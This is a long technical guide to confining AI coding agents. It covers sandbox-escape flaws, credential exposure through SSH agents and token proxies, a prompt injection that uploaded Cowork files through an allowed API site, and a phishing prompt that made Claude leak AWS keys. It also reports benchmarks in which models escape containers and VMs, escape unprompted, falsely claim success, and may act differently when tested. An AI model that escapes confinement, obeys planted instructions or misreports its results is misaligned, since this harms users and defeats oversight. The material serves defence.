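Ten of the twelve flaws were in the channels: five in networking, two in shared folders, two in copying and one in the socket relay. The other two were in control software on the host, and none was in the hypervisor. That zero is weak evidence of the hypervisors' safety, because Docker uses hypervisors from Linux, Apple and Microsoft, and a flaw in KVM is normally listed under Linux. Some people would also count the file server in CVE-2026-77179 as part of the virtual machine monitor, because it acts with the monitor's permissions. Still, Docker's own code for moving files and traffic has clearly needed the most repair.

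The most serious flaw combined both usual mistakes. Programs often delete a temporary file while it is still open. On a Mac, Docker's file server could reopen such a file from a stored path. If the guest had meanwhile replaced a folder in that path with a link, the server followed it. The guest could then read or change any file that the monitor's account could, which might be enough to run code on the host.

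Copying files instead of sharing a folder is still dangerous, because the copy command runs on the host. CVE-2026-17106 affected ordinary Docker as well as Docker Sandboxes. ronmasas explains in *CopyEscape* that a malicious container could change its files while Docker was packing them, then use links in the resulting archive to overwrite files on the user's machine. Docker says it fixed this in Docker Desktop 4.86.0, released on August 10, and ronmasas lists 0.38.0 as the fixed version of Docker Sandboxes.

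Exploiting the Git flaw took two steps. First, an agent with write access to the user's own repository added a setting that names a program for Git to run. Later, when the user fetched work from a sandbox that used a private clone, Docker ran Git on the host, and Git started that program with the user's permissions. The risk comes from using both modes on one repository, because a sandbox in clone mode has read-only access to the original and can't add the setting itself. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a related flaw in Claude Code that allowed code to run outside the sandbox through a combination of links and the same kind of Git setting.

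Users need at least version 0.53.0, which fixed the two flaws from November 12. The newest release in the notes from Docker (2026) is 0.54.1, dated November 24.

### Read-only folders that weren't

In CVE-2026-18171, Docker Sandboxes enforced read-only access to shared folders only in the container inside the guest. The file server on the host still accepted writes, so ordinary code in the sandbox could work out a folder's other path and write there. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) lists versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 as affected, so the release that fixed the copy flaw still had this one.

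Boxlite, another service that runs untrusted code in small virtual machines, had the same flaw. CIRCL's *RUSTSEC-2026-0147* explains that the library beneath it couldn't share a folder read-only. Boxlite therefore set the restriction when the guest mounted the folder, but code in the guest had enough privileges to remove it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42624* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 10, the maximum, compared with 5.7 for Docker's.

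### Unchecked options in Kata and Cowork

An attacker who can change a file server's settings can make it share the wrong folder. In Kata Containers before 3.31.0, anyone who could create a Kubernetes pod could add options to the file server's command line through an annotation, a note attached to the pod. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026) describes how an attacker could use this to make the server share the host's whole file system and switch off the server's own sandbox. A second annotation opened a debugging console in the guest, from which the attacker could mount the host's files. Kata accepted both annotations by default.

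GitHub scored this flaw 5.8 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.9. They used different versions of the scoring system, and GitHub counted all the harm as falling on systems other than Kata. The higher score is the better guide for someone running agents, because Kata is meant to protect the host. Code confined to an existing pod can't normally attach such notes, but a platform that lets customers write their own pod descriptions needs to reject them.

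Cowork's Windows version had a similar weakness in the service that controls its virtual machine. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the service accepted commands only from programs with Anthropic's signature. Researchers at the security company Armadin got around this by making Anthropic's signed program load their library. They could then run commands as root in the virtual machine and turn off its network filter, because the service passed on two options without checking them.

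Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability because the attacker must already be running code on the host. That is a fair reason not to call it an escape, since the attack goes from the host into the guest. But the service relied on each client to stay within its own session's limits, so a bug in the signed program could have the same effect as Armadin's library.

### Approved sites and name lookups

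A filtering proxy can work as designed and still let files out. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on Cowork that the security company Prompt Armor demonstrated in January 2026. Cowork's list of allowed sites included api.anthropic.com, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to Anthropic. The proxy allowed the upload because the site was on the list, and the files ended up in the attacker's account.

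Anthropic now says that putting a site on an allowlist grants access to every function the site offers. Its fix was to add a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to the Anthropic API and passes only requests that carry the machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for an attacker. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. However, code with root access in the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy.

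The fix covers only one site. Files can leak in the same way through any other approved site where an attacker can have an account, such as a code host that accepts uploads.

Proxies also miss traffic that doesn't go through them. Before a program connects to a site, it looks up the site's address on a name server, and that lookup can carry data. To send out the password "k7f2", code can look up k7f2.example.com, where the attacker runs the name server for example.com. The host's resolver forwards the lookup, and the attacker reads the password in it without the code ever connecting to a forbidden site. Docker Sandboxes forwarded every such lookup without checking its allowlist until version 0.33.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). Its ICMP block also failed after a restart, because Docker applied the block when it created a network but not when it rebuilt that network, according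 to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026).

### Rules for each channel

- **Moving files:** Copy files in and out where possible, because a copy command is open to attack only while it runs. Red Hat advises against using Docker's copy command on a running container that holds untrusted code. Copy the results into a new, empty folder outside any shared workspace.
- **Shared folders:** If the agent and the developer need to see each other's changes at once, share a single project folder and nothing above it. The host has to enforce that limit, so that root in the guest sees no more than the agent does. Companies can restrict which folders their employees attach to Anthropic's desktop app.
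- **Read-only folders:** Make the restriction real on the host. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-18171* suggests making the folder read-only in the host's operating system or sharing a throwaway copy.
- **Sockets:** Relay none by default. If a task needs one, fix its path in the host's configuration and keep it in a folder that the guest can't change.
- **Network:** List only the sites that the task needs, and check what an outsider with an account could receive through each. The proxy should look up the names itself and refuse any that aren't on the list. Block all other traffic from the guest, including direct name lookups and ICMP.
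- **Control software:** Only the operator should be able to choose mounts, users and network rules.

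## Keeping credentials and SSH agents out of reach

Even without escaping, code in a sandbox can use any login it finds there to act as the developer on other systems.

### What gets in

Some credentials get in through habit:

- **Environment variables** often hold API keys because many programs look for them there. A program that the agent starts normally inherits them.
- **Mounted configuration folders** contain whatever the developer's tools have saved. The .aws folder can hold cloud keys, and a file named .npmrc can hold a token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.
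- **Logins made inside the sandbox** usually leave a token there.

Some credentials become available inside a container by default. Many developers let their editor run a project's tools in a development container. Visual Studio Code's *Sharing Git credentials with your container* explains that its extension copies the user's Git settings into the container, lets Git reuse saved HTTPS logins there, and automatically forwards the SSH agent if one is running. An SSH agent is a program that holds SSH keys, not an AI agent. Macs typically run one by default, but it gives the container no access until it holds a key.

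Other tools do much the same, according to DevPod's *Reuse local credentials*, Docker's *Manage credentials* and a Cursor staff reply in the forum thread *Git credentials are not remembered inside dev container*.

| Tool | Saved HTTPS logins for Git | SSH agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | Shared | Forwarded automatically |
| DevPod | Shared, unless the user turns this off | Forwarded automatically |
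| Cursor | Not shared, at the time of the reply | Forwarding supported |
| Docker Sandboxes | Kept on the host; a proxy adds stored tokens | Forwarded by default, though newer agent packages have to request it |

A shared HTTPS login is riskier than a shared SSH agent in one respect. Code in the container can request the login token just as Git does and send it elsewhere for later use, whereas an SSH agent never reveals its private keys.

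### How SSH agent forwarding works

1. The developer loads a private key into the SSH agent on the host.
2. The editor or sandbox software creates a socket in the sandbox and relays everything sent to it to the SSH agent.
3. A program in the sandbox, such as Git, starts logging in to a server. The server wants a signature made with the private key over data unique to that connection.
4. The program sends the data through the socket. The SSH agent signs it and returns the signature.
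5. The program gives the signature to the server, which lets it in.

When an SSH agent is forwarded, the private key stays on the host, but the agent can't distinguish Git's requests from those of a malicious package. OpenBSD's *ssh_config* manual page warns that an attacker who reaches a forwarded agent can log in with any key loaded into it. A developer's GitHub key normally works for every repository she can write to, and the same agent may also hold the key to a production server.

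This access lasts as long as the connection to the SSH agent is open. Closing the connection prevents new logins but doesn't undo anything the code has already done, such as adding an attacker's key to a server.

Docker applies the sandbox's network rules to SSH connections, so code can't connect directly to a server they don't allow. But an attacker could start the login from another computer and have the code in the sandbox get the signature from the SSH agent, if that computer and the sandbox can exchange messages.

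### A phished prompt and a poisoned package

In February 2026, Anthropic tested what happens when a harmful instruction comes from the user. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt with a friendly request to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to read the AWS credentials in the home folder, encode them and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt.

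This was a single prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate for phishing. Anthropic also reports that attackers succeeded on about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt injection benchmark. It says the phishing worked because the model's defenses rely on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. It concludes that only limits on files and network traffic hold in such a case. A container with the .aws folder mounted and an open network connection would have leaked the same keys.

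The attack on Nx in August 2025 reached far more people. Nx is a build tool with about 6 million installs a week. Strumpflohner recounts in *S1ngularity*, the project's own report, that attackers stole the project's npm token and used it to publish malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours. An installation script took environment variables, the GitHub command-line tool's token and any npm tokens in .npmrc, according to SafeDep's *nx Build System Compromised Targeting Linux and MacOS developers*.

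The script also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the computer. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts turned off and told it to list files likely to contain secrets. The script then used the victim's GitHub login to upload everything to a public repository.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, including over 2,000 distinct secrets that Wiz confirmed were real. AI tools contributed little to this. About half the victims had one installed, but Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's limits on which folders it could read blocked almost a quarter of its searches. The AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases and produced some 20,000 files, which contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. Most of the damage therefore came from tokens stored in places where any script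 would look.

The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. The script uploaded data only if it found a working login for GitHub's command-line tool, so a sandbox without one would have prevented the upload.

### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

| Remedy | What hostile code in the sandbox can still do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token for one repository | Use the token, or send it elsewhere, until it expires | Someone has to keep issuing tokens |
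| SSH key that needs confirmation | Log in whenever the developer approves | The prompt doesn't show the destination |
| SSH key limited to chosen servers | Log in to those servers | All of GitHub counts as one server |
| Pushing from the host | Put harmful code in the commits | The agent can't publish its own work |
| Proxy that adds the credential | Anything the credential allows, while the sandbox runs | The proxy becomes part of the boundary |

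**Short-lived tokens.** According to Wiz, almost 90% of the GitHub tokens in the Nx leak still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories that exposed them. A token with a lifetime of one hour would have expired by then. Limiting a token to one repository also matters, because a script can use it within seconds of finding it. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a short-lived token with reduced rights for each session. That token can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

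An SSH agent can ask the developer to approve each use of a key. Miller, an OpenSSH developer, explains in *SSH agent restriction* that this was easy to abuse because the prompt didn't show which server the login was for. An attacker only had to wait until the developer expected a prompt. Miller thinks it's generally better not to forward an SSH agent at all.

**Destination limits.** OpenSSH 8.9 and later can restrict a key to particular servers and user names. This works well for a company's own machines. It does little for GitHub, where everyone logs in to the same server as the user "git", so a key limited to GitHub still gives access to all the developer's repositories. Keys with these limits also can't sign commits.

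The limits depend partly on the forwarding software marking requests to the SSH agent as coming from elsewhere. Miller warns that some relays don't do this, so the SSH agent treats the requests as local. The restriction on the final server should still hold, but code in a sandbox might be able to use a key that the developer meant only for the host.

Bugs have also weakened the limits. OpenSSH before 9.6 applied them only to the first key on a hardware token that held several (Tenable, *CVE-2023-51384*, 2023). A Go library silently dropped them when it added a key to a remote SSH agent (Vulners, *CVE-2026-39832*).

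**Pushing from the host.** The developer can review the commits in the agent's clone and push them from the host, so no repository credential has to enter the sandbox. The developer shouldn't build or test the branch on the host first, because that would run the agent's code outside the sandbox. This is the safest of the five remedies when a person is available, but it doesn't suit an agent that has to open pull requests overnight.

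### A proxy that adds the credential outside the sandbox

Docker Sandboxes can keep a token on the host and still let the agent use it. LangChain offers a similar proxy for its hosted sandboxes. Docker's works like this:

1. The developer stores the token on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain. The sandbox gets a placeholder, such as the text "proxy-managed".
2. A program in the sandbox sends an HTTPS request that contains the placeholder where the token would go.
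3. The proxy, which runs on the host, intercepts the request and checks its destination against the network rules and the list of sites that may receive the token.
4. If the site is on the list, the proxy writes the real token into the request's authentication header and forwards the request.
5. The proxy passes the reply back. If the reply to a sign-in contains new tokens, it keeps them and gives the sandbox placeholders.

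Docker notes that GitHub's command-line tool works this way without further setup. A malicious package that searches the sandbox finds only the placeholder, which is useless outside it.

The package can still use the token through the proxy. If the developer had stored a token with full access to her GitHub account, the Nx script would have failed to steal it but could still have created a public repository and uploaded the project's files. A proxy therefore works best with a token that already has narrow permissions.

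The site that receives a token can send it back, for example in an error message that repeats the request. For secrets a user has defined for a particular site, Docker removes matching values, including several encoded forms, from replies. Docker acknowledges that this can't catch every transformation, such as a secret split across two fields.

Docker has also narrowed where the proxy inserts these secrets. In August 2026, Docker said the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request. Code could presumably have posted a comment containing the placeholder, then read the comment to get the secret. The proxy now replaces the placeholder only in chosen headers.

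stack.watch lists two flaws in the proxy, both dated October 8, 2026:

- **CVE-2026-105452** (severity 5.9) let code add a second credential. The proxy inserted the real token but removed other credentials only if it recognized them as placeholders. Code could put an attacker's token in a different authentication header, and some services would then treat the request as coming from the attacker's account. Any files in the request would end up there, as in the earlier Cowork leak through an approved site.
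- **CVE-2026-105570** (severity 6.7) exposed the real tokens. The proxy decided whether to hide a sign-in reply by comparing the site's name exactly, including capital letters, but ignored capitals when it routed the request. Code could change a letter's case, reach the genuine site and receive the reply unmasked. If the user completed the sign-in, the reply included a refresh token, which can obtain further tokens after the first one expires.

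The second flaw let the code keep the tokens, which defeated the purpose of the proxy. Narrow, short-lived tokens would have limited the damage from this flaw too.

### Fetching packages and pushing one branch

Suppose an agent has to fix a login bug in a private GitHub repository. It needs public packages from npm, one private package from GitHub Packages, and a branch named `agent/fix-login` on GitHub. In Docker Sandboxes, the developer could set this up as follows:

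1. **Turn off SSH agent forwarding.** Nothing in the task needs it. In Visual Studio Code, removing all keys from the SSH agent before opening the container has the same effect.
2. **Allow npm's registry without a credential.** Anyone can download public packages.
3. **Create a token that can only read packages.** GitHub Packages needs the older, "classic" type, which can't be limited to one repository, so code in the sandbox could read every private package the account can. Docker's own instructions reuse the login of GitHub's command-line tool, which normally has much wider access.
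4. **Store that token on the host** for this sandbox and this site only.
5. **Push from the host.** The agent commits in a private clone, and the developer fetches, reviews and pushes the one branch.

These commands cover steps 1 and 4. The last one asks for the token, which keeps it out of the shell's history:

```console
sbx settings set ssh.agentForwardingEnabled false
sbx daemon restart
sbx secret set-custom --sandbox fix-login \
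    --host npm.pkg.github.com --env NODE_AUTH_TOKEN
```

Docker prints a placeholder, which the developer assigns to `NODE_AUTH_TOKEN` in the sandbox, and the project's `.npmrc` refers to that variable. A malicious package installed there could read the project and the private packages, but it would find no credentials for GitHub, AWS or npm.

If the agent has to push unattended, it needs a second token, limited to this repository and valid for a day. GitHub can't limit a token to one branch, so the token should belong to a separate account, with a repository rule that lets that account push only to `agent/fix-login`. The developer stores this token for the sandbox under Docker's `github` service. Git has to connect over HTTPS, because the proxy can't add a token to an SSH connection.

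Permission to push a branch can expose other secrets. Strumpflohner explains that the Nx attackers used a GitHub token with write access to put a malicious script on a new branch and start the project's publishing job on it. The script then stole the npm token that the job used. The repository's automated jobs should therefore have no access to secrets when they run the agent's branch, at least until someone has reviewed it.

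During cleanup, it is safer to delete the sandbox before the narrow token. If the developer also keeps a general GitHub token in Docker for all sandboxes (the default scope), removing the narrow token first makes the general one available in the sandbox again.

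## Testing a boundary before relying on it

After choosing a boundary and limiting what crosses it, a developer still has to test whether it works. Researchers have measured how well AI models break out of containers and virtual machines. Their results show which weaknesses matter, but the developer has to check her own computer for them.

### Eighteen planted weaknesses

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure whether AI agents can break out of containers. Marchand and colleagues at the institute and Oxford University planted a known weakness in each of its 18 tasks. Four tasks involve Kubernetes, eight a container's settings or runtime, and six the kernel. The weaknesses include privileged mode, a mounted Docker socket, two old runc flaws, Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe.

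Each container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container can't reach the researchers' own systems. The model succeeds only by submitting a line of secret text stored in a file on the virtual machine, outside the container. It gets a command line, a network connection and, in most tasks, root access in the container. The model is told that it should escape and is allowed to, but not which weakness is present.

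Each model tried each task five times, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. The large models reliably escaped through the easiest weaknesses, such as privileged containers and writable host folders. On tasks of medium difficulty, which would take a professional between half an hour and two hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved any of the harder tasks. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

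Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task in the benchmark at least once. It had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of earlier models. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the model's own attack crashed the sandbox. An operator should therefore treat an unexplained sandbox crash as a possible escape attempt and save the logs before restarting anything.

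The paper's main results give Opus 4.5 an overall success rate of 49% of attempts (95% confidence interval 39% to 59%), and the later update gives 56%. The 49% is safer to quote because the paper reports it with its interval and under the original budget. The 56% may instead be the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, since it would match 10 tasks out of 18.

Every task contains a known flaw, so these percentages show how likely a model is to find and exploit an existing flaw, not how likely an agent is to escape from a patched, correctly configured container. The researchers also left out attacks on hypervisors and processors, and nobody monitored the containers or tried to stop the attacks.

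Failed attempts are hard to interpret too. GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, partly because it gave up early: in 92% of its failures, it stopped before using its whole budget. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of its failures. Anyone who asks an agent to test a sandbox needs a secret file like the benchmark's, because the agent's own report isn't reliable.

While building the benchmark, the researchers also saw models ignore the planted weakness and escape by easier routes. Two of these escapes used the virtual machine's remote login service, which the container could reach over Docker's network. One model guessed the default password, and another used a default key that anyone can download. The researchers had focused on the container and overlooked an ordinary service next to it, an easy mistake to make on a laptop too.

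### GPT-5.6-Cyber against a virtual machine

SandboxEscapeBench relies on a virtual machine to hold any model that gets out of the container. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on that kind of boundary. An engineer at the security company gave GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on a Linux development computer and told it to read a file on the host. The agent worked for about 12 hours with little help and tried three routes:

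1. **A known KVM flaw.** Within about an hour, the agent had written its own attack for Januscape, which Kim had disclosed a few weeks earlier. The attack crashed the host, and the agent never completed it.
2. **The network library.** The engineer installed the newest kernel that Debian 12 offered. The agent then escaped by combining two flaws in libslirp, a library that connects virtual machines to the network. The library's developers had fixed both, but Debian 12 still shipped the old version. One of the flaws had no CVE number.
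3. **New flaws.** The engineer rebuilt QEMU and libslirp from their latest source code, leaving out every QEMU feature that the machine didn't need. The agent escaped again with a combination of four flaws, one in QEMU, two in KVM and one in libslirp. Three were zero-days when the agent found them. Linux's developers had already fixed the fourth, but the fix hadn't reached Debian's kernel because nobody had recognized it as a security problem.

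Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the Januscape attempt only crashed the computer, so two is the fairer number.

The conditions favored the agent. The engineer expected crashes, so they ran the agent on the host, gave it a login to the virtual machine, and planned to check the final attack for cheating. On the host, the agent could presumably learn more about the host's software than code inside the virtual machine could. The engineer had also turned off the kernel's protections against processor side channels. The agent noticed this and tried to use it, but the results were too unreliable. Debian 12 is an older release that receives only selected fixes. A person also had to restart the computer whenever it froze.

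These limits only partly account for the last escape. It didn't depend on the processor protections being missing, and a newer distribution would have removed only one of the four flaws it used. Removing that flaw might have stopped this attack, though the agent might also have found a replacement.

The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker. It did freeze the host by exploiting kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed, and Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time. Firecracker is clearly a harder target than QEMU, though the PwnEscape team escaped from Firecracker in November.

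Some readers thought the post's title went too far. They argued that libslirp isn't among the parts of QEMU meant to withstand hostile guests, and that people who need isolation should use passt, a newer replacement. This is a good answer to the libslirp escape but a weaker one to the final escape, which also needed two flaws in KVM, the hypervisor that Firecracker also depends on.

Others pointed out that a model can only find flaws that already exist, so developers with the same models can find and fix them first. That may well make virtual machines safer in a few years, but it doesn't help people whose distribution hasn't shipped the fixes. In this test, Debian 12 lacked existing fixes for several of the flaws the agent used.

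### Ability and inclination

In both tests, the model had instructions to escape. When a coding agent is fixing an ordinary bug, the risk also depends on how likely it is to try to leave the sandbox without being told to. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems.

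Anthropic measures this inclination with a test called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help with the task. According to a Chinese news report, 杨's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (2026), the test has 26 flawed sandboxes, including containers, gVisor and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The task may sound urgent, but it never tells or permits the model to leave the sandbox.

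Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The result also matters to people who can't get Mythos, because Fable, the version open to everyone, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

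Other figures from the Siren tests are very different because they count different behavior. 杨 reports that Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used something outside it without reasonable authorization in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5.

None of these figures is a rate for everyday work, because the scenarios are designed to tempt the model. The models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from a general behavior audit. Anthropic has published little about how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, so nobody outside the company can correct the 3.1% for it.

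Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report any obstacle. Such instructions take little effort to write and are worth including for any agent, but they don't protect against a malicious package, because the package's code runs without any input from the model.

### An acceptance test for one laptop

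A boundary can also be missing when everyone believes it's there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic didn't find one of the four cases, which happened in January, until August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Trying to open a public website before each test would have exposed the mistake. Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* reports that Anthropic's revised procedure includes escape checks before each run.

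A developer can do the same on a small scale. Suppose she runs the agent on a Linux laptop, in a container from the corrected Compose file, which mounts only a separate clone of the project. She has since removed the published port and attached the container to a Docker network marked `internal`, which has no route to the internet. The agent can reach the internet only through a proxy in a second container, which allows connections to the model's servers and npm's registry.

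| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | One mount, no capabilities, an active seccomp filter | Any extra mount or power |
| Forbidden reads | A search finds only the file planted in the clone | The search also finds the file planted outside |
| Forbidden connections | npm's registry answers and nothing else does | Another site, a direct connection or a name lookup works |
| Host services | Every port on the laptop refuses or ignores the container | A database or login service answers |
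| Updates | The laptop is running the fixed kernel within her time limit | An update is waiting for a restart |
| Shutdown | All activity stops within seconds and stays stopped | The container comes back, or its token still works |

These six checks would catch the kind of mistake that even the early models in SandboxEscapeBench exploited easily, but passing them all wouldn't rule out unknown flaws like the ones GPT-5.6-Cyber found.

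The developer tests the boundary in a new container where the agent has never run, because hostile code already inside could falsify the results. She also runs the commands herself rather than asking the agent to run them.

### Settings

The first command below prints the settings Docker applied to the container, and the second prints what the kernel is enforcing on a process inside it.

```console
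docker inspect "$(docker compose ps -q agent)"
docker compose exec agent \
    grep -E 'CapBnd|NoNewPrivs|Seccomp:' /proc/self/status
```

Docker's output should contain none of the settings that the corrected Compose file removed. In the kernel's output, `CapBnd` should be all zeros, so no process in the container can gain a capability. `NoNewPrivs` should be 1, and `Seccomp` should be 2, the value for an active filter. If the two outputs disagree, the kernel's is more reliable.

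A value of 2 doesn't show which rules the filter contains. If the developer uses a custom profile, she also needs to compare it with Docker's current one.

### Forbidden reads

To test file access, she creates one empty file in her home folder and another in the clone, then searches the whole container for both. This is safer than trying to read a real SSH key, which would appear on the screen if the container had access to it.

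```console
touch ~/outside-marker ../project-agent/inside-marker
docker compose exec agent find / -name '*side-marker'
docker compose exec --user root agent find / -name '*side-marker'
```

Both searches should find `inside-marker`. If they don't, the search isn't working, and the absence of `outside-marker` proves nothing. If either search finds `outside-marker`, somebody has mounted too much. Permission errors for some folders are normal.

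The search as root matters because code may gain root inside the boundary. In a virtual machine it matters more than the other search, because only a search as root would have revealed the mount behind SharedRoot.

The developer also prints the container's environment variables. On this laptop they should contain the agent's login for its model and no other secret.

### Forbidden connections

She runs these four commands inside the container, where the usual environment variables send web traffic to the proxy:

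```console
curl -m 5 -I https://registry.npmjs.org/
curl -m 5 -I https://example.com/
curl -m 5 -I --noproxy '*' https://1.1.1.1/
getent hosts example.com
```

The request to npm's registry should succeed, which shows that the network and proxy work. The proxy should refuse example.com. The third command bypasses the proxy and should fail to connect. The last command looks up an external hostname and should print nothing, since name lookups can also leak data.

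The proxy's log should contain the request to npm and the refused request to example.com. If the log is empty, the developer will have no record of what a misbehaving agent tries to contact.

### Services on the host

GPT-5.6-Cyber looked for host services it could reach from the virtual machine before it turned to new flaws in QEMU and KVM. It found a print server with a known flaw that Debian 12 hadn't fixed, and only AppArmor kept the model from using that flaw to read the secret file.

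On the laptop, `ss -tuln` lists the ports where programs are waiting for connections. It shows a test database on port 5432 and a remote login service on port 22, both listening on all of the laptop's network addresses. The developer finds the laptop's address on the container's network with `docker network inspect` and tries each port from inside the container. Both services answer, so the laptop fails this check.

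The `internal` setting worked as designed. It blocks the route to the internet, but Docker normally still gives the laptop an address on the internal network, and any service that listens on all of the laptop's addresses also listens on that one. The developer sets the database to accept connections only from 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, and turns off the login service, which she never used. When she repeats the check, neither port responds. Recent versions of Docker can also create an internal network on which the host has no address.

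A password on the database wouldn't have been enough to pass the test, because the agent could still have tried common passwords, as a model did in SandboxEscapeBench, or attacked a flaw in the database.

### Days from fix to installation

To measure how quickly fixes reach the laptop, the developer picks a recent kernel flaw and writes down four dates. For Copy Fail, they might look like this:

| Event | Date in 2026 |
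|---|---|
| Fix enters Linux's main source code | April 1 |
| Attack script becomes public | April 29 |
| Laptop installs the distribution's update | May 4 |
| Laptop restarts and runs the new kernel | May 11 |

The laptop was vulnerable for 40 days after the fix first appeared and for 12 days after anyone could download the attack. The update log would have made this exposure look much shorter because it records only when the fix was installed. The developer then closed the lid each evening for a week instead of restarting, which was necessary before the fix took effect. `uname -r` prints the kernel version in use, which she can compare with the newest one installed.

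The count should begin when the fix becomes public, even if the distribution takes weeks to ship it. A capable model can work out a flaw from its published fix, and Trail of Bits now considers a distribution with rapid updates a requirement. The developer should make the same measurement for runc and Docker, and for the virtual machine monitor if she uses one.

No standard sets the right number of days. For a laptop, a reasonable limit is to restart within two days of the distribution's update, and to run no unattended agents while an attack is public but the update isn't out. This laptop doesn't meet that limit, and restarting it weekly wouldn't be enough. The developer needs a notification when a new kernel is waiting and, if her distribution is slow to release updates, a different distribution.

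### A rehearsed shutdown

For the last check, the developer starts a harmless background program in the container that writes the time to a file in the clone every second. She then stops the container from the host:

```console
docker compose kill agent
```

The last timestamp in the file shows how long the shutdown took. She waits a minute to check that no new lines appear, then restarts the laptop and checks that the container is still stopped. The corrected Compose file has no restart policy, so Docker should not start the container again. With `restart: always`, Docker would start it again after the reboot.

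Stopping the container doesn't cancel a login that its code has already copied elsewhere, so the rehearsal should include revoking the agent's login at the model provider and confirming that the provider rejects it. The developer should also practice this from her phone, because a kernel attack can freeze the whole laptop, as it did in the Trail of Bits test.

Before deleting the container, she copies the container and proxy logs to a folder the agent can't reach. Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because it had kept the transcripts.

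A script can run the checks on settings, files, connections and host services before each agent run, and keep the agent from starting if any check fails. The update check is worth running after each important kernel fix. The shutdown is worth rehearsing again whenever the developer changes the sandbox software or gives the agent a new credential.
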